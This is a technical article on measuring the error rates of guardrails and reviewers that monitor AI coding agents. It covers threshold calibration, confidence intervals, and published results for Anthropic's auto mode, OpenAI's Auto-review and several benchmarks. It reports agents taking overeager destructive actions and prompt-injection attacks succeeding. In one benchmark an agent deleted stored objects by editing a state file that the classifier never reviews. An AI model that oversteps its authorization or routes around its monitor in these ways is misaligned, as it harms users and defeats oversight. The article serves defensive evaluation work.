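Suppose a developer scores 100 safe actions and sets the threshold just above the highest score. The false-block rate on those actions is 0%. But the next safe action is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of the 101, so the guardrail has a 1 in 101 chance of blocking it. The true false-block rate therefore averages about 1%. More generally, if the threshold is just above the $k$-th highest of $n$ safe scores, the guardrail blocks $k-1$ of those actions, but its average chance of blocking a new one is

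$$\frac{k}{n+1},$$

provided that the new action comes from the same source and no scores are tied.

Tuning a threshold to maximize Youden's J also inflates the reported detection rate, as Levis and colleagues found. The remedy is to set the threshold on one group of cases, the calibration data, and measure the error rates on another. The results will usually be a little worse than those from the best threshold for the test data, and this gap is the difference between NIST's actual and minimum cost.

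Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds on separate safe runs. They take the highest danger score in each run, sort these $n$ scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the target share of safe runs with a false alarm. With 99 runs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score, and a new safe run has a 5% chance of reaching it. Because the method uses whole runs, errors on successive actions don't have to be independent.

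Chen and colleagues give three settings for SAFETY SENTRY. The autonomous setting limits the over-ask rate to 5%, the conservative one limits the under-ask rate to 5%, and the balanced one, at $\tau = 0.68$, minimizes the sum of the two rates. At the balanced setting, the over-ask rate was 5.05% and the under-ask rate was 4.96%. Choosing the balanced threshold on separate data instead of the test set lowered it only to 0.65. This small change is unsurprising because the correct decision was to execute or ask on about 1,000 of the 1,436 test steps, so a single threshold could overfit only slightly.

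Testing on a new service changed the error rates much more. On Mailu, an email system that Chen and colleagues kept out of training, the over-ask rate was 16.5% and the under-ask rate 7.7%. Even among the services used in training, the balanced threshold varied from 0.78 for a password manager to 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Some of that variation is probably chance, since the test set averages only 86 steps per service. The error rates also depended on which agent proposed the actions. Across four combinations of language model and agent software, the over-ask rate ranged from 4.8% to 9.9% and the under-ask rate from 5.5% to 14.7%.

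### Safe cases of a new kind

More calibration data reduces the error from tuning, but it doesn't help if the data differs from the cases the guardrail will handle in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* tested this with DonkeyRail, a guardrail that flags an email agent's reply if its wording closely resembles the records the agent retrieved. Such copying can pass a planted instruction on to the next agent, but users also have good reasons to ask for quotations and reused templates.

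A rule fixed before data collection set DonkeyRail's threshold just above the fourth-highest score among 192 legitimate replies, so at most three of them could raise an alarm. On new replies of the same kind, the expected false-alarm rate would be 4/193, or about 2%. None of the 192 calibration replies raised an alarm for either of the two models that wrote them. In the test, which used new request templates and new formats for the source records, DonkeyRail flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies by GPT-6 Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 by GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9%).

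In an earlier evaluation that used the same templates for calibration and testing, the calibrated threshold gave no false alarms. A developer who split the replies at random would therefore have seen no problem. Splitting by template, customer or date is safer because the test then contains work that the calibration data did not. Both the templates and the formats changed in the experiment, so it can't show which caused the failure. The stricter threshold also caught far fewer attacks. Of the 19 Luna replies that passed a working instruction to later agents, DonkeyRail caught 11 at its default threshold and one at the calibrated threshold.

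Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar failure in detectors of jailbreak prompts. Four of the detectors used a language model's internal signals, such as its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. A fifth measured only how unusual the wording was. The researchers set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then tested the detectors on real users' prompts from two collections, ToxicChat and WildChat. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

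A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise even when new prompts come from the same source. About ten of the 200 lie above it, so the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Tehabsim and colleagues allowed for this by comparing their results with an upper bound of about 9%, and most of the results exceeded it. MTK's false-positive rate was lower when they set its threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts instead of Dolly prompts, so the small sample doesn't explain the failure.

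Correcting the threshold greatly reduced the detection rate. On Llama-2, MTK with the Dolly threshold caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve kinds of jailbreak, but flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts, it flagged 5.4% of prompts and caught 57.0% of attacks. Reporting the 96.5% beside the 5% false-positive rate on Dolly would be accurate about both test sets, but no real user would get that combination. At a 1% false-positive limit, MTK caught 12.5% of attacks. No detector based on internal signals caught more than 41.6% on any of the four models at that limit, although the detectors' average AUCs were as high as 0.962.

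For some attacks, detection changed abruptly with the threshold. One kind of jailbreak appends optimized text to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of these jailbreaks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, and all of them at a threshold that flagged 7.6%. The test had 500 benign prompts, so the two thresholds differ by 11 false alarms. MTK's scores also depend on a stored set of example prompts. Replacing 200 of its 800 malicious examples with ones that resembled this attack raised detection on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven kinds of attack from 78.5% to 72.7%.

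Thresholds can also fail to transfer when a guardrail screens agents' actions rather than prompts. Lin and colleagues calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up gradually, and kept the same thresholds elsewhere. It raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs in SafetyDrift, 9.8% in ASSE-Security, 13.6% in Agent Security Bench and 29.4% in AgentDojo. They describe this as a demanding test of transfer and suggest recalibrating on data from the setting where the guardrail will be used. In their live test on ASSE-Security tasks, they used a target of 60% false alarms on safe runs, yet the agent finished 47 of 52 benign tasks. The target is therefore a poor guide to usefulness on other tasks.

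### When the underlying model changes

A threshold can stop producing its reported rates even if the cases stay the same. In the earlier example, guardrail A's safe scores average 0, its unsafe scores average 2, and its threshold is 1.645. Suppose an update to the underlying model adds 0.5 to every score. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.92, but the false-block rate rises from 5% to 12.6% and the detection rate from 63.9% to 80.4%. If the update subtracts 0.5, the false-block rate falls to 1.6% and the detection rate to 44.2%.

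Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such changes for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's hidden states. They trained each probe to flag harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. Then they replaced the underlying model with a newer release and left the probe and threshold alone. They made 18 comparisons using 16 public updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while no AUC changed by more than 0.006. Four of the comparisons show the range:

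| Update | New false-positive rate as a multiple of the old | Detection before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base version to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Tülu 3, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.987, 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

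In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple is higher than those averages imply because Shire and Kim computed it separately for each of 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts and then averaged the results. The last row is more worrying for safety because the probe's detection rate fell by half while it raised fewer alarms, so users would have had no reason to complain.

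Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group of updates, most of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version, a change few deployed guardrails would go through. In the second group, which has later releases and training steps, three of nine comparisons crossed the line, and the prompt format also changed in two of those. The study therefore gives only a rough idea of how often an ordinary upgrade would cause trouble. It also covers only open models with up to 9 billion parameters. A guardrail that prompts a hosted model could have the same problem when the provider replaces that model.

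The same shift in scores raises the false-block rate by a larger factor when the false-positive limit is stricter. Adding 0.5 to every score under guardrail A multiplies a 5% false-block rate by 2.5 and a 1% rate by 3.4. Shire and Kim found the same tendency. The rate at least doubled in five comparisons with a 5% target, and in ten with a stricter target.

After an update, the developer can easily check for the problem by scoring stored benign prompts with the new model and counting how many reach the threshold. Over 156 combinations of update and model layer, this count identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on changes in AUC. The count also correctly cleared 88.6% of the other cases. Setting a new threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to within about 2% of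 its target, so a 1% target gave an average between 0.98% and 1.02%.

The reset doesn't restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral update in the first row, detection was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. Measuring that loss requires labeled unsafe cases as well as benign ones. Attackers who adapt to a guardrail also change its miss rate, because they look for unsafe actions that it scores as safe.

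### How uncertain a measured rate is

Even when nothing changes, a rate from a small test can be far from the true one. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show by how much. For a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ independent cases, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval. Unlike the simpler formula of the rate plus or minus two standard errors, it never goes below 0% or above 100%, and it works fairly well for small samples and rates near either end.

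With Wilson intervals added, the safety rates from Lin and colleagues' live test of DreamGuard look less decisive:

| Guardrail | Unsafe cases that ended safely | Safety rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 48 | 18.75% | 10–32% |
| TRACES | 27 of 48 | 56.25% | 42–69% |
| TS-Guard | 32 of 48 | 66.67% | 53–78% |
| DreamGuard | 35 of 48 | 72.92% | 59–83% |

The test is large enough to show that DreamGuard is much better than no guardrail, but DreamGuard leads TS-Guard by only three cases. Reporting the results to two decimal places suggests far more precision than 48 cases can give.

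Lin and colleagues ran the experiment three times and report a standard deviation of 2.08 percentage points for DreamGuard, equal to one case out of 48. This measures how much the result varies when the same cases are run again. The interval of roughly 12 points on either side also accounts for variation between samples of cases, and a buyer will have different cases. TS-Guard's standard deviation was zero, but its true safety rate could still differ from 66.67%.

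The same calculation helps separate real changes from noise in the earlier results. DreamGuard's 3.7% false-alarm rate on SafetyDrift matches one of 27 safe runs, with an interval of 0.7% to 18%. Its 29.4% rate on AgentDojo is well above that interval, so the threshold did transfer badly. SAFETY SENTRY's error rates on Mailu match 16 needless questions in 97 steps and 3 missed questions in 39. The interval for needless questions is 10% to 25%, clearly above the 5.05% on the main test. The interval for missed questions is 3% to 20%, so the apparent rise from 4.96% could be chance.

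If a test finds no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. The probability that a guardrail with error rate $p$ makes no errors on $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. A guardrail that misses none of 48 unsafe actions could still have a miss rate of about 6%.

Measuring an error rate, rather than only bounding it, requires 30 observed errors under the earlier rule of thumb. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, ask for at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at the setting of interest. With 30 errors, the count has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the true rate has roughly a 90% chance of being within 30% of the measured one. Their software marks where the error count falls below 30 on a DET plot, as a warning to read the rest of the curve with caution. DreamGuard had 13 unsafe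 cases that ended badly and 5 unfinished benign tasks, both well short of 30.

Brümmer and de Villiers apply the rule to calibration data as well as test data. If a developer sets a threshold so that ten of 1,000 safe actions score above it, the intended false-block rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 30 of 3,000 above it, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.4%. Brümmer and de Villiers developed their methods after NIST moved to a much lower false-alarm rate in 2010. In their view, NIST had underestimated how many trials the new measure needed, and teams at first didn't know how to calibrate their systems for it. Their own team made more trials by pairing recordings of different speakers. A guardrail developer can usually get more safe actions from ordinary logs.

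### Two guardrails on the same cases

Two overlapping intervals don't prove that two guardrails are equally good. When both face the same cases, a paired test is more sensitive, because it ignores cases that are easy or hard for both. Suppose that guardrail X succeeds on $s$ cases where Y fails, and that Y succeeds on $t$ cases where X fails. If neither is better, each of these $s+t$ disagreements is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $s > t$, the exact two-sided p-value is

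$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{t}\binom{s+t}{i}\frac{1}{2^{\,s+t}}.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. In the DreamGuard comparison, $s - t = 3$. The evidence is strongest if DreamGuard succeeded on three cases where TS-Guard failed and TS-Guard never succeeded where DreamGuard failed. Even then, $p = 2/8 = 0.25$. If DreamGuard alone succeeded on six cases and TS-Guard alone on three, $p$ would be 0.51. When all disagreements favor the same guardrail, at least six are needed for $p$ to fall below 0.05.

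Lin and colleagues nevertheless report $p < 0.05$ for DreamGuard against TS-Guard, from a paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test on individual cases. With yes-or-no outcomes, that test also uses only the cases where the two guardrails' outcomes differ. The 52 benign cases can't account for the result, because the agent finished 47 of them with each guardrail. The test may have pooled all three repetitions, which would give DreamGuard a net lead of nine and could produce a low p-value. But running the same 48 cases three times doesn't make 144 independent cases. The published counts are therefore weak evidence that DreamGuard is better.

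Confirming a difference of this size would take a much larger test. If the true safety rates were 72.92% and 66.67%, a test using separate cases for each guardrail would need about 840 unsafe cases per guardrail to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If both guardrails faced the same cases and disagreed on 15% of them, about 300 cases would be enough. In live tests, some disagreements come from the agent behaving differently on each run, which reduces the benefit of using the same cases. Researchers can reduce this effect by running every case several times and comparing the guardrails' average results on each case.

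### Cases that come in groups

The intervals and tests above assume independent cases. Agent benchmarks often break this assumption by reusing tasks. AgentDojo's 629 security cases use only 27 injection tasks, so a guardrail that fails to recognize one injection may fail in dozens of cases. Actions in a single run are related too, because they share a user, a goal and often a project.

A simple formula gives the size of the problem. If $n$ cases come in equal groups of $m$, and the correlation between two outcomes in the same group is $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

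$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With 3,000 actions from 100 runs of 30 actions each, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 770.

A researcher who doesn't know the correlation can resample whole groups, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The researcher randomly draws as many tasks as the test contains, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the cases from each task drawn. They calculate the error rate, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. For a benchmark like AgentDojo, both the user tasks and the injection tasks need resampling.

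*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* resamples legitimate replies by request template, using 24 templates with eight replies each. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged 70 of 192 Luna replies, or 36.5%. Treating the replies as independent gives a Wilson interval of 30% to 43%, while resampling by template gives 21.9% to 51.6%, more than twice as wide. The interval is wider partly because resampling varies the mix of tasks, and DonkeyRail flagged many quotations but no ordinary acknowledgments. Even the wider interval leaves out uncertainty about requests unlike those 24 templates. For calibrated thresholds, the paper's resampling also leaves out uncertainty in the threshold, which it keeps fixed. Shire and Kim include this uncertainty by setting a new threshold on each random split.

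### How many safe cases a 1% claim needs

Showing that a guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of safe actions takes at least 300 independent safe actions, even if it blocks none of them. Each false block raises the number required. The second column below gives the approximate number of cases needed to put the one-sided 95% upper limit on the false-block rate at 1%. The third gives the chance that a guardrail with a true false-block rate of 0.5% would pass.

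| False blocks allowed | Safe cases needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% |
| 1 | 470 | 32% |
| 2 | 630 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,700 | 76% |

A test with 300 safe actions would therefore fail most guardrails that are twice as good as the claim requires. The developer should set the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result passes makes a false claim more likely.

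If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions, it takes about 3,000 safe actions to observe 30 errors. The Wilson interval for the false-block rate is then 0.7% to 1.4%. If the actions come in runs of 30, with a correlation of 0.1 between actions in the same run, the same precision takes about 11,700 actions from 390 runs. Those actions also need to resemble the customer's work, since file edits give little information about false blocks on database commands.

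By the same rule, measuring a 5% miss rate takes about 600 independent unsafe cases. These are much harder to collect because ordinary logs contain few of them and someone has to recognize and label each one.

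## What do the published figures for deployed coding-agent reviewers show?

Collecting hundreds of unsafe cases is hard even for the developer of a popular coding agent. Anthropic had 52 real unsafe cases when it published error rates for auto mode in March 2026. A month later, OpenAI published figures for Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex, and measured its safety on synthetic cases.

### Auto mode's two settings

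Auto mode exempts reads, searches and edits inside the project from review by the classifier, and it keeps a user's narrow allow rules. It sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review. Shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project go to the classifier, which at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long fixed prompt. The prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as force-pushing over a repository's history, and a few exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. The fast filter and the reasoning stage get the same prompt except for the final instruction.

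Anthropic reports error rates for the filter alone and for both stages together:

| | False blocks, 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second row shows the results users get. The reasoning stage receives only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can release an action but can't block one the filter let through. It released about 810 of the 850 safe calls that the filter flagged (95%) and about 11% of the flagged unsafe actions.

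Adding the second stage works better than only raising the classifier's threshold. If scores followed bell curves like those in the A and B example, a classifier with the filter's error rates would catch only about 59% of unsafe actions at a threshold high enough to cut false blocks to 0.4%. The two stages together caught 83%.

Running the filter alone would still suit some users. Compared with the two-stage version, it would catch about 10 more of every 100 unsafe actions but block about 8 more of every 100 safe ones. If 1% of actions are unsafe, that trade-off is worthwhile only when a miss is at least 77 times as bad as a false block. If 0.1% are unsafe, a miss must be about 780 times as bad. At that lower rate, the two-stage version is better than no reviewer if a miss is at least five times as bad as a false block, which is probably true when the miss deletes a database.

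These trade-off estimates depend on very few unsafe cases. The 17% matches 9 misses out of 52, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. An average over several runs of the classifier could give 6.6%, but Anthropic doesn't explain the number.

The way Anthropic collected and used the 52 cases probably makes both miss rates too low. The cases come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or a later check flagged it, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the filter and compare designs. A classifier given the agent's prose and the tools' outputs did worse on the set. One given only the tool calls missed fewer unsafe actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

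The false-block rate comes from a much larger sample. Forty blocks in 10,000 calls give an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The true uncertainty is greater because calls from the same session are related. Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 calls include reads and edits that skip the classifier. If half the calls skipped it, the false-block rate among reviewed calls would be about 0.8%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not consented to a force-push. Rewording the prompt to fix this did more harm than good.

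### Auto-review's approval rates

In April 2026, the model behind Auto-review was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1% of escalated actions, and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures describe the same decisions. Their snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which the reviewer denied seven of 720 requests, shows how the denominators differ:

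$$\frac{713}{720} \approx 99.0\%, \qquad \frac{9{,}280+713}{10{,}000} = 99.93\%.$$

A change to the sandbox could alter the first figure even if the reviewer stayed the same. Suppose OpenAI let 360 of the approved requests run inside the sandbox. The reviewer would then approve 353 of the remaining 360, or 98.1%, and would look stricter, while the second figure would stay at 99.93%.

Neither approval rate measures safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on both. They come closer to measuring false blocks. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the 0.9% it denied would be the false-block rate if all those approvals were sound. But they also warn that tired or inexpert users approve commands without understanding them, so some of the denials were probably right.

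For safety, they report detection rates on several sets of test cases:

- Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.
- It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories: remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside services. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the rate was 90.2%.
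- On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, it caught 96.1% of runs.

Trębacz and colleagues report the 99.3% in the main results and the 90.2% in a footnote. They explain that most of the extra misses were actions the reviewer rated as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of these cases are mislabeled, and the true detection rate over all categories is higher than 90.2%.

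The MonitoringBench figure counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so a long run gives the reviewer many chances to catch it by accident. At the snapshot's denial rate of about 1% per reviewed action, a reviewer that denied actions at random would flag about 9% of runs with ten reviewed actions and 62% of runs with 100. Without the share of safe runs that Auto-review would have flagged, it is hard to know how much of the 96.1% reflects real detection. Trębacz and colleagues also don't give the number of cases in any of the three tests, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for the results.

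### Why the two products can't be ranked

Anthropic's Auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions and OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7%. These figures don't show that Auto-review is safer, because Anthropic used cases from real sessions and OpenAI used synthetic ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic cases, although those tested a different kind of harm.

The ranking on false blocks depends on the denominator. Auto-review denied 0.97% of reviewed actions in the snapshot, more than double auto mode's 0.4%, but 0.07% of all actions, less than a fifth of auto mode's figure. Whether 0.97% or 0.07% is the right comparison for Anthropic's 0.4% depends on what the 10,000 tool calls included.

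The two reviewers also cover different boundaries. OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, lists as a limitation that the reviewer judges only requests to cross a boundary. If an agent wrecks files that the sandbox allows it to change, Auto-review does not check that action. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left Codex out of its comparison of command reviewers because most of the harms in its benchmarks would never have reached Auto-review in the default sandbox. Counting those harms as misses would measure the sandbox policy more than the reviewer's judgment.

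One test did run the two products on the same attacks. Anthropic commissioned it from the company Trajectory Labs and reported the results in August 2026. The testers made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each configuration, using 72 scenarios ten times each:

| Agent | Successful attacks without the reviewer | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, with auto mode | 0.09% on average | 0% |
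| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto-review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds. Auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop, because the Claude models ignored nearly all of them on their own. The result favors the Claude products as a whole, but gives very little evidence about which reviewer is better. Anthropic also advises treating the results as a measure of the underlying models, because the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. It notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before the article appeared.

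With only 72 different scenarios, the true success rate against auto mode on new ones could be as high as about 4%, by the rule of three. The published comparison also has no completion figures, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work either reviewer stopped.

### AmPermBench's ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode, run in April, on requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope. The benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts that ask the agent to delete old git branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts vary in how specific the request is, how many targets it could cover and how much damage a mistake would do. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also has a colleague's job for the same ticket.

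For each prompt, fixed rules determined which targets the user had authorized. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running as the agent in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools, attempted 253 state-changing actions. A Claude Opus model then compared each action with the authorized targets. A person who labeled 50 of the actions agreed with the Opus model on 44.

| | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
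|---|---|---|
| Canceling jobs | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| All actions | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| Only actions the classifier saw | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions (interval 73.8% to 87.4%, from resampling whole prompts) and blocked 19.8% of safe ones. It was therefore no more likely to block an unsafe action than a safe one, and Youden's J was slightly below zero.

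That comparison makes auto mode look worse than the results for any single task do, because more than half of the unsafe actions came from one task and more than half of the false blocks from another. When the agent canceled jobs, auto mode blocked unsafe actions more than four times as often as safe ones. In the service task, the agent retried blocked commands, which inflated the number of false blocks. Ji and colleagues report a false-block rate of 29.5% for that task by dividing the 13 false blocks by all 44 actions, but dividing by the 40 safe actions gives 32.5%.

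Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits that never reached the classifier. The benchmark keeps the state of its simulated services in files such as `objects.json` inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it edited the file instead, and auto mode allows such edits without review. This gap matters for projects whose files control live infrastructure. In an ordinary software project, a user can undo the edit through version control, so the 70.3% miss rate on actions the classifier reviewed is a better measure of its performance.

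Even 70.3% is about four times Anthropic's 17%, but the choice of test cases explains much of the difference. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, and they reject a direct comparison with Anthropic's rate. To know that a job belongs to someone else, the classifier would often need the output of the command that listed the jobs. Anthropic withholds tool outputs so that planted instructions can't reach the classifier, and accepts that the classifier then can't tell where the agent got a job's name. AmPermBench concentrates on this weakness, so its miss rate doesn't predict how auto mode performs in everyday work. The miss rate does support Anthropic's finding that the classifier is poor at judging how far a user's consent extends.

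The safe actions were also harder to judge than usual. Restarting a production service looks risky even when the user asked for it, whereas most of the 10,000 calls in Anthropic's sample were probably routine. In the high-risk versions of the prompts, auto mode blocked 25% of unsafe actions, up from 12% in the low-risk versions, but the false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. The classifier was stricter when the stakes were higher, but no better at telling authorized targets from unauthorized ones.

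Measured over whole tasks, auto mode made little difference. The agent finished 38 tasks safely (29.7%) with permission checks turned off and 42 (32.8%) with auto mode. Ji and colleagues ran each prompt once, so the difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

### Harm hidden in the code a command runs

A classifier that reads commands can also miss harm because the command looks harmless. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. In one, `make migrate` updates a database as requested but also drops three tables. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command, but harmless code inside the tool. Since the classifier sees the same text in both versions, catching more of the harmful tasks means blocking more of the safe ones.

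With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own reviewer, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox that can undo it and examines what changed before deciding. Harm fell to 6.9% and false blocks to 2.0%. They designed these tasks around evidence that only Caper collects, so a buyer should expect a smaller gap on other work.

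Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 command-line tasks, where 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper in its place. The same agent without a reviewer caused harm in 19.7% of tasks, but it ran outside Claude Code, so that comparison doesn't isolate the classifier's effect. Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier, so none of these results describes the product as sold.

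### Anthropic's August evidence

By August 2026, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with the human approval it replaces. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many approve by reflex. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

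The disagreements split 800 to 6, so chance can't explain the difference. But Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in this test, or how often the testers refused them. This matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Pairing the 89% with the 0.4% from March would combine figures from different test sets and different versions of the classifier, which Anthropic changed in the meantime.

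The dangerous commands may also have been easier to catch than real ones. A command swapped in midway through a session has little to do with the user's request, and the classifier checks for that. Real overeager actions usually grow out of the request, and auto mode missed 17% of those in March, compared with 11% of the swapped commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, the 11% would be a less reliable estimate of the miss rate on new commands than one would expect from 1,053 sessions.

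Evidence from real use has a different weakness, which is that it covers only flagged sessions. Anthropic took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The article doesn't give the share of all sessions that the pipeline flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, that kind of harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making it slightly more common with auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

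The drop in the miss rate from 12% to 7% came from a two-week project with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository, and Apollo retested it, including on attacks it had withheld. Among the withheld attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The 12% and 7% figures cover both the shared and the withheld attacks, so the improvement on new attacks may be slightly smaller.

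A stricter threshold alone could also cut misses from 12% to 7%. On the bell-curve model, that would raise a 0.4% false-block rate to about 0.9%. But the classifier also missed some attacks it had previously blocked, which suggests that something else changed too, because a stricter threshold wouldn't cause new misses apart from random variation between runs. The extra information probably improved the classifier's judgment. But Anthropic published no false-block rate from before or after the change, so readers can't tell how much of the drop in misses came from blocking more.

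More people now depend on these reviewers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. An October update to the August article announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, but gave no new error rates. The latest published false-block rate for auto mode on ordinary work therefore appears to be the 0.4% from March, which was measured on an earlier version of the classifier. For Auto-review, OpenAI still refers readers to the April results.

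## How do recent agent-safety papers report their results?

Anthropic and OpenAI measure misses and false blocks on different data and leave out much of what a buyer needs to combine the two measurements. Researchers who propose a guardrail have more freedom to run the same agent with and without it, at several settings, and report every result. Twelve papers from 2026 show how often they do this.

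The twelve papers are a convenience sample. They include papers on guardrails that others use as baselines, newer papers that compare against those guardrails, and related work that came up in searches. The counts describe these papers and give only a rough idea of the field.

### Twelve papers, coded on the same questions

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Guard, which checks each tool call before it runs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the results of actions by agents that operate a computer's interface. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) switches nine security settings on and off across six coding agents.

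| Guardrail or benchmark | Where it measures both safety and usefulness | Settings shown | What determines the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | Live tasks; labeled steps | 1 live, 2 on steps | Whether "controversial" counts as unsafe |
| AgentDoG | Labeled runs | 1 | The model's verdict |
| StepGuard | Live tasks; labeled runs and steps | 1, plus a differently trained version | Training |
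| SafePred | Live tasks | 1 | A "predefined" threshold |
| STEPSAFE | Replayed runs | 2 | Rewards in training |
| StepShield | Labeled runs | 1 | The judge's prompt |
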